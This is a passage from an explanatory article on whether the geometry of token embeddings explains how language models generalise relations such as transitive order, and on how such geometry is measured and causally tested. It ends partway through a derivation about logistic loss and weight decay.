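# Geometry of learned token embeddings as an explanation of relational generalisation in language models

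## Token embeddings, relational tasks and what would count as an explanation

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. These numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in space, so a set of embeddings has a geometry in which points may sit close together, line up or form a ring. Researchers who train models on facts about related items have repeatedly found a geometry that resembles the relation. Items with a rank order lie roughly on a line, and numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock, lie on a circle.

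Many of these models also answer correctly about pairs of items that never appeared together in training. In some cases, this may well be because the model has arranged the items' embeddings in the right way. But an embedding is only the starting point of the computation, and whether its position matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

### From a question to a prediction

Say that a model has learned in training that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob taller than Carol, and that it now has to compare Alice with Carol. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, put questions of this kind to a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with only one layer, which makes the whole path short enough to follow. The question arrives as three tokens: "Alice", "taller than?" and "Carol". The answer is a single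 further token, "yes" or "no". (Singh's model picks between two relation symbols, which comes to the same thing.)

The model's embedding matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary. The model first copies the rows for the question's three tokens, then adds to each copy a learned vector that marks the token's position in the question. Carol's row in the matrix is the same whoever else the question mentions.

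Attention then moves information between positions. The model will read its answer off the last position, the one that holds Carol, so what matters is what arrives there. Call the three vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, an attention head replaces x₃ with

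x₃ + (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃)M

where M is a learned matrix and the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to one. The head sets the weights by scoring how well each position's vector matches the last one. Singh's model has two such heads, and their outputs add. After this step a single vector carries information about both Alice and Carol.

The feed-forward layer works on that vector alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Ferrando and colleagues, following earlier work, compare this to a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present. A bare fact such as "Alice with Bob, yes" could be stored in this layer.

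The last step is the unembedding, which uses another set of learned vectors, one for each token the model might produce. The model takes the dot product of the final vector with each of them to get a score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" scores higher than "no", the model has answered that Alice is taller. Larger models repeat the attention and feed-forward steps many times before the unembedding, but otherwise work the same way.

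Suppose that training has placed the three people along one direction of the embedding space by height, with Alice at 3, Bob at 2 and Carol at 1. Attention can bring Alice's 3 to Carol's position, the matrices can subtract Carol's 1, and the unembedding only has to check whether the result is above zero. This works even though training never paired Alice with Carol. If the later layers had instead stored a separate answer for each pair, they would have no answer for this one. The geometric explanation is appealing for this reason, and the mechanism is workable, but the positions alone don't show whether a given network uses it.

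### Embeddings are not hidden states

A hidden state is the vector at a given position after a given layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far (they leave out a rescaling step). The token "Carol" therefore has one embedding, but its hidden state changes from layer to layer and differs depending on whether it comes after "Alice" or "Bob".

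Token embeddings and hidden states are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "embedding" for both, and several studies cited for the geometry of embeddings actually measured hidden states. Singh examined token embeddings in the small model, but hidden states, layer by layer, in the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One practical reason for the switch is that a pretrained model may split "September" into two tokens, so the word has no single embedding. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, likewise track a small model's embeddings during training and pretrained models' hidden states across layers.

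Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, report that their model learns "a linear embedding". Their plots show final-layer hidden states, with one point for each *pair* of items. The items were images, which the model received as features precomputed by another network, so there was no learned lookup table to inspect.

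The significance of order among a model's vectors depends on the layer they come from. A single matrix multiplication turns a final-layer hidden state into the answer. In any model that answers correctly, those vectors must therefore already separate "yes" from "no", so some order among them is close to guaranteed. Order in the token embeddings exists before the network has computed anything, so it is part of what the model has stored. Order in a middle layer could have been computed by earlier layers from embeddings that have no order.

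### Pairs that training left out

Relational generalisation means answering correctly about pairs or chains of items whose relation never appeared in training but follows from relations that did. Which answers count as generalisation therefore depends entirely on how the experimenter splits the data. In Singh's design, the model trains on neighbouring items in a hidden order, with each pair shown in both directions, and is tested on every other pair. With 15 items there are 210 ordered pairs. The model sees 28 in training and has to infer the other 182. A model that only memorised the training pairs would answer all 28 correctly and have to guess at the rest.

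A high test score does not by itself show that a model has learned the order. Geerts and colleagues point out that the items at the two ends are special. The tallest person, for example, wins every comparison in the training data, so a model can learn "Alice always wins" without learning any order. With only Alice, Bob and Carol, the one untrained pair is Alice and Carol, and that rule is enough to solve it. A chain needs at least five items to have an untrained pair that includes neither end, namely the second and fourth. In the 15-item case, 132 of the 182 test pairs contain no end item.

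It is odd to call the inferred answers correct, because nothing in the training data shows that the relation is transitive. The same training examples could describe "taller than", which is transitive, or "beat at chess last week", which is not. A strategy that covers only neighbouring pairs fits the data just as well as one that also orders distant pairs, so Geerts and colleagues treat success on distant pairs as a sign of the model's learning biases.

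Other studies split training and test data differently. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained on a 30% sample of all sums of two numbers modulo 113 and tested on the rest, so the test pairs are of the same kind as the training pairs. Minegishi and colleagues hold out two-step chains whose individual steps the model has learned, and separately hold out correspondences between two sets of entities. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, train a model on every link in a graph and on some complete paths, then test it on paths to other endpoints. Their training data therefore includes examples of path-finding, whereas Singh's includes no distant pairs of any kind.

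Noroozizadeh and colleagues also name two ways of storing the facts. In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary keys, and a weight matrix records which items go together. In a geometric memory, the positions of the embeddings reflect the relations, including indirect ones. Both can reproduce the training facts, so training accuracy doesn't show which one a model uses.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

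So far the model has stored its facts in its parameters, which is called in-weights learning. The alternative is in-context learning, where the prompt supplies the facts ("Alice is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carol") and the parameters do not change. Geerts and colleagues compared the two using two kinds of training sequence. For in-weights learning, they kept the same ranking of items throughout and filled the prompt with unrelated pairs and random labels, which carried no information about the ranking. For in-context learning, they drew new items and a new ranking for every sequence, so that memorising any one ranking was useless, and the prompt listed every neighbouring pair with its true order.

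If Alice is the tallest in one prompt and the shortest in the next, her token embedding cannot encode her height, because it is the same in both. The model has to form any arrangement by height in its hidden states as it reads the prompt. Results from such prompts are therefore never direct evidence about stored token embeddings. Relations learned from a prompt may also generalise differently from relations learned during training, as they did in experiments by Geerts and colleagues.

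### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the prediction error, where θ stands for all the parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step then shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to λ times the learning rate, unless the gradient of the prediction error counteracts it. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so a parameter that did nothing useful lost a thousandth of its size per step. Weight decay is usually expected to favour tidy embeddings because an arrangement that serves many pairs at once may need smaller parameters than a list of separate answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues doubt that pressures of this sort explain the geometry they find, because it also appears where it is no more compact than a lookup table.

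Grokking is generalisation that appears abruptly, long after a model has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in networks whose accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect well after they had overfitted. Fitting and generalising normally happen together, so the delay lets researchers study how embeddings change between the two.

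Delayed generalisation alone proves little about embeddings. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a waiting time that is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, up to a point where too much decay prevents generalisation and then fitting altogether. They also note that simple linear models, whose features never change, can show delayed generalisation with the same dependence. Weight decay is not always needed either. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition without weight decay, using a different network trained on 80% of the pairs.

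### Three claims about an arrangement

Plotting embeddings takes only a trained model, a few lines of code and a method such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When the plotted items lie in order along a line, it is very easy to infer that the model reasons by using their positions on that line. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability research tends to reward persuasive explanations over ones that are faithful to the network. In Singh's paper, for example, the abstract offers "a mechanistic account of transitive inference", but the closing section describes the observations as correlational and makes no causal claim.

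Plots of a network's representations can mislead about what it computes and how. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) describes networks that solve the same task by fundamentally different mechanisms yet look alike under PCA. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes networks that compute the same function with different geometries. The difference between geometry and mechanism also matters in practice. If the model compares heights using positions on a line, moving Alice along that line should change all her comparisons at once. If it instead stores the answer for each pair, correcting one answer may leave the others unchanged.

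It helps to separate three things that someone might mean by saying that the geometry explains the success:

1. The arrangement accompanies success.
2. The model's later layers use the arrangement to produce the answer.
3. The arrangement is why the model generalises, so that it would not do so without it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank interpretability findings on a similar ladder, from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at a higher level, and they find that researchers often describe associations in causal language.

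To show that an arrangement of token embeddings accompanies relational generalisation, a researcher has to measure it in models that generalise and in comparable models that do not, or in one model before and after it starts to generalise. A plot of one successful model is not enough to show this, let alone that the arrangement explains the generalisation.

Testing whether a trained network uses a geometric structure requires intervening on the network. For example, one could move Alice's embedding along the line until it lies below Carol's, change nothing else, and see whether "yes" becomes "no". In ablation, researchers remove a component and check what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with one from another input and check whether the output changes. A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one because, as Barez and colleagues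 caution, a model may carry the same information by a second route. Still, visible structure sometimes goes unused. Nanda and colleagues found six prominent frequencies in their model's embeddings, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Sai Sumedh R. (2026) found that a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had curved number geometry but relied largely on linear representations to compare numbers.

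Showing that the model generalises because of the arrangement requires intervening in training, since a network that uses a line might have generalised another way if the line had never formed. For example, if the embeddings of 15 people are arbitrary but linearly independent, some matrix will map each of them to the right height, so the later layers could do the ordering even if a plot of the embeddings showed no order. The direct test is to train the same model with the arrangement blocked, for instance by freezing the embeddings at random values, and see whether it still answers the unseen pairs correctly. Even then, a failure could come from the loss of trainable parameters, so the comparison needs a control for that.

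A less invasive experiment is to encourage the arrangement during training. Hwang and Park added training terms that favour compact embeddings and found that generalisation could come sooner, though the speed-up was smaller than when they penalised violations of the task's own rules, such as a + b = b + a. Such a speed-up does not show that generalisation depends on the arrangement.

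## How an arrangement of embeddings is measured and how its use is tested

People can disagree about whether the points in a plot form a line, so researchers also compute scores from the embeddings. In the scores below, hᵢ is the embedding of item i. Each score is misleading for some arrangements. The scores apply equally to hidden states.

### Lines and rings

PCA subtracts the average embedding from every vector before it finds its directions, and each direction after the first, u₁, is at right angles to the ones before it. If λₖ is the variance along the k-th direction, the share on the first component is

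ρ₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

If the first component's share of the variance is near 1, the items lie close to a line. For a ring, the corresponding measure is the combined share of the first two components. The share does not depend on which item is where, so 15 people lined up alphabetically score as high as 15 lined up by height. Two tight clusters also score high.

Correlation with true rank brings in the order. Each item's position on the first component is πᵢ = hᵢ · u₁, and the score is the ordinary correlation between position and rank:

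r = Σ(πᵢ − π̄)(i − ī) / √(Σ(πᵢ − π̄)² · Σ(i − ī)²)

The sign of the correlation is arbitrary, because PCA does not fix which end of a line comes first. The correlation can be high even when many neighbours are out of order. If 15 people are evenly spaced along a line in order of height, and the first swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, half of the 14 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order but the correlation is still 0.975. Conversely, five people at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are in perfect order but have a correlation of only 0.89.

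Choosing the component after seeing the results inflates the correlation. For a pretrained model, Singh reports the best of the top three components, which is reasonable because a model with many other features may not represent order on its leading component. But if ten items had random positions, a single component would reach a correlation of 0.5, in either direction, about 14% of the time, and the best of three would do so more than a third of the time.

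For numbers that wrap round, from 0 to p − 1, the usual score is Fourier power. At frequency k it is

P(k) = ‖Σₙ hₙ cos(2πkn/p)‖² + ‖Σₙ hₙ sin(2πkn/p)‖²

where k counts how many times a wave repeats as n goes once round. If a few frequencies hold most of the power, the embeddings consist mainly of a few waves. A circle needs both a cosine and a sine, and the power does not check for both. Embeddings that contain only the cosine put all their power at one frequency, but they fold the circle flat, so that n and p − n land on the same point. Low frequencies are ambiguous for a different reason. Numbers spaced evenly along a straight line, with no wrapping at all, have about 61% of their power at the lowest frequency (leaving out k = 0, which only records the average).

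Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a version of this that works for any graph, based on the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 in the entries for linked nodes. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the nodes that range from smooth to jagged. For a ring, they are sines and cosines. Random embeddings project about equally onto all of them, while embeddings that reflect the overall shape of the graph project mostly onto the smoothest few.

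### Graphs and offsets

A cosine-similarity heatmap is a coloured grid with one cell per pair of items, showing

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

If bright cells in the heatmap match closeness in the graph, the embeddings carry information about the graph. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can miss a perfectly linear arrangement. Suppose the embeddings of 15 items are −7, −6, …, 7 times the same vector, as Singh derives for an idealised model under weight decay. Every cosine is then 1 or −1, except those involving the item at zero, which are undefined, and the heatmap shows solid blocks that don't reveal the order of the items within them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a heatmap in which only direct neighbours are bright is also inconclusive, because information about distant nodes may still be present along a few directions.

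Another option is to correlate embedding distance ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ with task distance over all pairs. Task distance might be the number of places between two people in a ranking or the number of links between two nodes. This method doesn't require choosing a component. However, the 105 pairs among 15 items come from only 15 vectors, so a significance test that treats the pairs as independent is much too lenient. Singh instead uses distance along the first component, |πᵢ − πⱼ|. This adds little information beyond the rank correlation, because items in order along a line automatically get further apart as their ranks do.

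Dirichlet energy looks only at linked items:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if items i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and the examples below count each link once. One example places two countries and their capitals in two dimensions, with France linked to Paris and Japan to Tokyo.

| Arrangement | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo | Energy | Cosine between the two offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
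| Original | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 9 + 9 = 18 | 1 |
| All vectors doubled | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (6, 0) | (6, 2) | 36 + 36 = 72 | 1 |
| All on one point | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| Capitals moved closer | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

Doubling every vector quadruples the energy without changing the shape. Minegishi and colleagues note that embeddings can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, which raises the energy slightly. Dividing the energy by the vectors' total squared distance from their average removes the effect of scale (18/10 and 72/40 are both 1.8). The third row has the lowest possible energy, but there the model can no longer tell the items apart.

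The last row matters most for analogies. Its energy is a ninth of the original's, but the offset from France to Paris is now at right angles to the offset from Japan to Tokyo, so no single offset represents "capital of". The energy falls as linked items get closer, whether or not their offsets match.

Parallelism measures the offsets directly, as the cosine in the last column of the table. Minegishi and colleagues use a variant for a model in which a special token f asks for an item's counterpart:

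cos(h′ₜ − hₛ, h_f)

where hₛ is the source item's embedding, h′ₜ the target item's *un*embedding and h_f the embedding of the special token. Parallelism ignores how long the offsets are. It can also be high for the wrong pairs. In the original arrangement, matching France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris still gives a cosine of 0.8, and if the capitals were 10 units away instead of 3 it would be 0.98. Any two well-separated groups have nearly parallel offsets between them, so the useful figure is how far the right pairing beats the wrong ones.

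### The same answers from different geometries

Take the original arrangement again and divide every first coordinate by 10. The energy drops from 18 to 0.18. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix, a small change to that matrix, scaling the first coordinate back up by 10, restores exactly what the layer computed before. In general, for any invertible matrix Q, replace each hᵢ by Qhᵢ and the next layer's matrix W by WQ⁻¹. Then

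(WQ⁻¹)(Qhᵢ) = Whᵢ

and every output is the same. Straight lines stay straight and equal offsets stay equal, but a circle can become a long ellipse, and distances, angles and variance shares all change. If the embeddings are linearly independent, some Q will turn them into any other linearly independent set of the same size, including one that looks random.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinear step, and derived a formula for every pair of matrices that fits the training data as well as possible. If the inputs are single tokens, the first matrix is the embedding table. In one task, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and they found a solution whose hidden vectors form an elephant when plotted. The similarities between items in that solution reveal nothing about the hierarchy,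 but the outputs are just as accurate. Networks that compute different functions can also have similar representations.

A nonlinear network's hidden activations can also change, within limits, without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images until they resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the training set.

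Training can remove most of this freedom. Suppose an embedding a and an output weight b are single numbers that must multiply to 6. The pairs 1 × 6 and 2 × 3 work equally well, but weight decay penalises a² + b², which is 37 for the first and 13 for the second. The penalty is smallest, at 12, when both equal √6. Braun and colleagues prove for matrices that, among all optimal solutions, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same dot products between hidden vectors. These solutions can differ only by rotations and reflections, which do not change distances, angles or variance shares. Robustness to random noise in the weights has a similar effect.

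Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data is enough by itself to force items into a task-like arrangement, at least in these simple linear networks. The arrangement of the hidden vectors gives no information about how well the network will do on a second dataset.

Transformers are less free than that in some respects. Several later layers read the same embedding, so each must undo any change of coordinates. Most models also rescale each vector by its own size, which rules out most choices of Q. Models that use one table for both embedding and unembedding, as the main transformers of Noroozizadeh and colleagues do, allow few changes other than rotations and reflections. But Minegishi and colleagues train without weight decay by default, so the minimum-weight result doesn't guarantee anything about distances in their models. Small starting weights may help. The digit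 network started with them and had task-like similarities after training, before anyone reshaped it.

### Arches and waves in PCA plots

PCA can also produce striking shapes from data with very little structure. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between items, and got two horseshoes, one for each party.

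Their explanation needs only an order and a similarity that fades with distance. Place n items at equal intervals and let the similarity of items i and j be exp(−|i − j|/n). The first two components are then approximately

sin(3.67(i/n − ½)) and cos(6.39(i/n − ½))

up to a constant. The first runs from one end of the order to the other. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, and the smoothest pattern that manages this rises to the middle and falls again. Plot one against the other and the result is an arch. Later components must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, so they swing back and forth more often and look like waves. If the method had accurate distances for every pair, it would return a straight line. The bend comes from having reliable information only about nearby items.

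A small example shows how little the embeddings need to contain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe a chain of items with the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Neighbours share a coordinate, and all other pairs are exactly the same distance apart, so nothing in the distance between the second and fourth items distinguishes it from that between the second and fourteenth. With 15 such items, the first principal component still correlates with rank at 0.85. It holds only 15% of the variance, which is why a paper should report both numbers. (Mixing each of a set of random vectors with its neighbours' has much the same effect.)

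Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", in which PCA finds waves in signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the algebra for the shifted case. Suppose that every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

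aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA therefore finds a component shaped like the bump and another shaped like its slope z′, although no neuron computes a slope. Embeddings could have the same form if each coordinate peaked at a different item in the order. Dyer and Kording stress that very different datasets can have the same principal components.

An arch in a plot can still reflect a real ordering of the items. In the voting data, the order along the curves broadly agreed with outside ratings of how liberal each member was. But an arch does not show that the model stores the items on a curve, or that a ring has partly formed. Distances in the full space can help distinguish an arch from a ring, because the first and last items on a ring are neighbours.

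### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels. The analyst keeps the vectors fixed, assigns the ranks to items at random and recomputes the score, repeating this about a thousand times. If the true ranking scores higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each shuffled run has to repeat every choice made in the real analysis, including taking the best of three components. Shuffling also accounts for the dependence among the 105 pairs. It cannot test the share of variance, which is calculated without the labels, and the chain of overlapping vectors would pass easily because its neighbours really are similar.

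Comparing the model with an untrained copy shows how much structure was there before training. A small model with random embeddings usually has none, and Singh's plot at the start of training looks random. This control matters more for hidden states in a pretrained model. For instance, "twenty-one" and "twenty-two" may share a token, so their averaged vectors would be similar even with random weights. A comparison with trained models that fail to generalise is still needed.

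Researchers should also repeat training from several random seeds, since one run could organise its embeddings by chance. Minegishi and colleagues average over three seeds. Researchers have to average the scores, because each run has its own coordinate axes and embeddings from different runs cannot be averaged directly.

### Tests of whether the model uses the arrangement

Even a well-controlled score measures only the embedding vectors. Other methods test how the rest of a trained network uses them. Probing is the weakest of these, followed by ablation, patching and steering. Freezing the embeddings tests a separate question about training.

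A linear probe predicts an item's rank as a weighted sum of its coordinates. Such a sum can fit any ranking of linearly independent embeddings, even a false one, so the probe has to be tested on items it was not fitted on. Singh leaves out one item at a time. Minegishi and colleagues use a more flexible probe, a matrix W fitted so that hᵢᵀWhⱼ indicates whether items i and j stand in a given relation, and reach 81.1% accuracy. If the embeddings are linearly independent, some W can reproduce any table of pairwise answers, so this accuracy should be compared with that of the same probe on random embeddings. A successful probe shows at most that the information is available to the network, which may not use it.

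Noroozizadeh and colleagues replace the middle layer of a very small network with one that can only rescale the embeddings along their main directions. They then check whether, for every node, the network still scores all of that node's neighbours above any other node. If it does, the similarities between embeddings encode the links. A failure is inconclusive, since different scaling values might have worked. Success shows what the modified network can do with the embeddings, but does not show that the original network uses them in the same way.

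Ablation changes the network's input by removing a direction u of length 1, replacing each h with h − (h · u)u. The test is whether this makes the answers worse than removing a random direction that carries as much variance. It is least informative where the geometry is clearest. If the items lie exactly on a line, removing its direction puts them all on the same point. The model will fail, but only because it can no longer distinguish Alice from Carol, and a lookup table would fail just as badly for the same reason.

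Replacing Carol's whole token embedding with Alice's gives a trivial result, because it is the same as asking about Alice. A more useful patching experiment replaces only the component of Carol's embedding along the height direction with Alice's. If the model then answers as though Carol had Alice's height, that component carries the height information the model uses. Patching whole hidden states in later layers can show where the relevant information is, but not how it is arranged. Minegishi and colleagues list targeted patching as future work and describe much of their evidence as correlational.

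Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction u to a vector h, giving h + αu, so it can test positions that no item occupies. If Alice, Bob and Carol are still at 3, 2 and 1 and steering moves Carol to 2.5, a model that compares positions should now treat Carol as taller than Bob but still shorter than Alice. If the model used a table of stored answers, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. The added vector might instead just make the model more likely to answer "yes", which researchers can check by asking the question both ways round. If the model is comparing positions, moving Carol up should make "yes" more likely for "Is Carol taller than Bob?" and less likely for "Is Bob taller than Carol?" Large steps are risky because they can produce vectors unlike any the network processed in training. For months and other items on a curve, researchers can steer along the curve instead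 of in a straight line.

Even a convincing steering result does not show that the network needed the arrangement to generalise. Freezing the embeddings at random values, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues do for path-finding, tests this, but it also reduces the number of trainable parameters, so it needs a control. One option is to train a second model with its embeddings frozen in the arrangement that an earlier, successful model learned. The two models then have the same number of trainable parameters and differ only in the arrangement. If the model with random embeddings generalises just as well, the arrangement in the embedding table was unnecessary, though the later layers may have built a similar one in the hidden states.

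## Ordering items after seeing only neighbouring comparisons

Transitive inference is working out that Alice is taller than Carol from how each compares with Bob. Psychologists studied it in children long before anyone looked for it in neural networks. Piaget thought children couldn't do it until about the age of seven, when they grasp the logic. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children failed only because they forgot the comparisons. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes how they drilled children on four pairs of rods (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), which let them ask about B and D, neither of which is at an end of the series. The standard task now has seven items, with the six neighbouring pairs used for training and all 21 pairs for testing, according to *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free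 and Model-Based Learning*.

Humans and animals usually do better on pairs that are far apart in the order, which is called the symbolic distance effect. The rhesus macaques in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* judged distant pairs faster and more accurately. They were almost perfect on items six places apart while still making many errors on neighbours.

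That would be odd if they were reasoning link by link, because a longer chain has more links to get wrong. It makes sense if they compare noisy positions on a line. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, write the chance of a correct answer for two items d places apart as

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ = 3, the chance is 63% for neighbours and 98% for items six places apart. The effect is therefore a sign that something is subtracting ranks. It does not reveal where the ranks are stored, which matters a good deal for the experiments below.

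### A line that forms and then fades

Singh trained one-layer transformers on chains of 10, 15 and 20 items, showing them only neighbouring pairs. The models were tiny, with about 50,000 parameters and 32-dimensional embeddings (64-dimensional for the longest chain). Singh trained them for up to 50,000 steps and tried a range of weight-decay strengths for each chain length.

The models fitted the neighbouring pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, together with the share of the embeddings' variance on the first principal component. At the best point of the 15-item run, position along that component correlated with true rank at 0.96. The other two chain lengths showed the same general pattern. The models also showed a distance effect, in which their confidence (the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's) grew with the distance between the two items, even where accuracy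 was already at its maximum.

With weight decay unchanged, accuracy on distant pairs and the linearity of the embeddings both peak and then fall. Singh therefore takes all the measurements at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on distant pairs. Because these are also the test pairs, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated. The 0.96 describes the model at that checkpoint, not at the end of training.

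The decline somewhat supports Singh's case, because the line and the generalisation appear and disappear together. But both could depend on something else that changes during training, such as how much the feed-forward layer contributes. The evidence is correlational, and Singh leaves interventions to future work.

Singh also looked for the same pattern in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". Digits correlated with rank at about 0.81, though only on the second component, because "0" sat far from the other digits along the first. The correlation was 0.41 for months and in between for sizes, although the paper's summary contradicts this by placing sizes ahead of digits. The correlations hardly changed from layer to layer. The directions that best predicted rank in each domain were nearly at right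 angles to each other, so the model seems to have no general-purpose direction for order.

Singh attributes the low correlation for months to the calendar being a cycle, which does not fit on a line. That may be right, but a low correlation is not evidence of a ring, since twelve randomly placed points would reach 0.41 on a given component nearly one time in five. The probe is also weak evidence about transitive inference, because Singh gave the model single words and never asked it to compare any, and because its training text presumably contained many comparisons between distant items.

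### Erasing the rank direction

Russin and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers on 100 different orderings of the same items. One ordering made up 20% of the training sequences, so the networks memorised it. The researchers then found the direction that encoded rank in that ordering, both in the token embeddings and after each layer, and erased it from every item at every layer.

After the ablation, accuracy on the familiar ordering fell substantially when the networks had to answer immediately. It stayed largely intact when the relations were in the prompt and the networks could write out intermediate steps. This second result answers the usual objection that ablation may have stopped the networks from telling items such as Alice and Carol apart, because they would need that ability to reason step by step. The same intervention on Qwen3-32B, a much larger pretrained model, made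 it less accurate at comparing the populations of US states but again preserved its step-by-step reasoning.

So at least some transformers use a rank direction to produce their answers. However, the experiment does not explain Singh's result. It erased the direction from hidden states as well as token embeddings, so it does not show how much the embeddings contributed. The networks also had no training stage limited to neighbouring pairs, so the erasure removed access to stored ranks that they may not have inferred from neighbours.

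In a separate experiment, Russin and colleagues finetuned networks on the neighbouring pairs of a single seven-item order. The networks answered distant pairs correctly and showed the distance effect. However, they had already learned to solve transitive problems in earlier training, which may be why they treated the new relation as transitive.

### Why weight decay favours a line

Singh offers a mathematical reason for the line to form. Suppose that the rest of the network reads each embedding hᵢ along one fixed direction w of length 1, giving item i the position sᵢ = w · hᵢ, and that it answers by comparing positions. Number the items from lowest to highest. Fitting the training pairs then means keeping neighbours at least some margin γ apart:

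sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Many sets of embeddings satisfy this. Assume that weight decay picks the one with the smallest total squared length, Σ‖hᵢ‖².

Any component of an embedding at right angles to w increases its length without affecting the comparisons. The solution with the shortest embeddings has no such components, so every embedding lies on the line through w.

The spacing takes one more step. Sliding all the items along the line together leaves the gaps as they were, and the total is smallest when the positions average zero. In that case

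Σsᵢ² = (1/N) Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ)²

where N is the number of items and the sum on the right runs over all pairs. The distance between two items is the sum of the gaps between them, so shrinking any gap lowers the total. The cheapest solution therefore shrinks every gap to γ.

For four items and a margin of 1, the positions are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Three pairs are 1 apart, two are 2 apart and one is 3 apart, so the sum of the squared distances divided by the number of items is (3 + 8 + 9)/4 = 5. The squares of the positions also sum to 5.

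Singh's plot departs slightly from equal spacing. The middle items bunch together, and the two end items lie further out than equal spacing would put them. The paper presents this as a prediction of the same argument, because an end item takes part in only one comparison and so can move outwards with little increase in the sum of squares. But the proof already allows for end items having one neighbour, and it still gives equal spacing. Moving the outer two items to −2 and 2 satisfies every requirement but raises the sum from 5 to 8.5. Moving an item outwards increases the sum most at the ends, because squares grow faster as numbers get larger.

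### Where the stretched ends could come from

The stretching does follow if the fixed margin is replaced by the kind of loss that Singh used in training. With two possible answers, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) for a gap of g. It has no threshold. A wider gap always lowers it, but by less and less. With weight decay added, the quantity to minimise is

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + (λ/2) Σ sᵢ²

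where gₖ is the gap between items k and k + 1.

Now move every item above gap k up by a tiny amount. Only gap k changes. The loss falls at a rate of pₖ = 1/(1 + e^(gₖ)), which is also the probability that the model gets this pair wrong. The penalty rises at a rate of λ times the sum of the positions that moved. At the best solution the two rates are equal:

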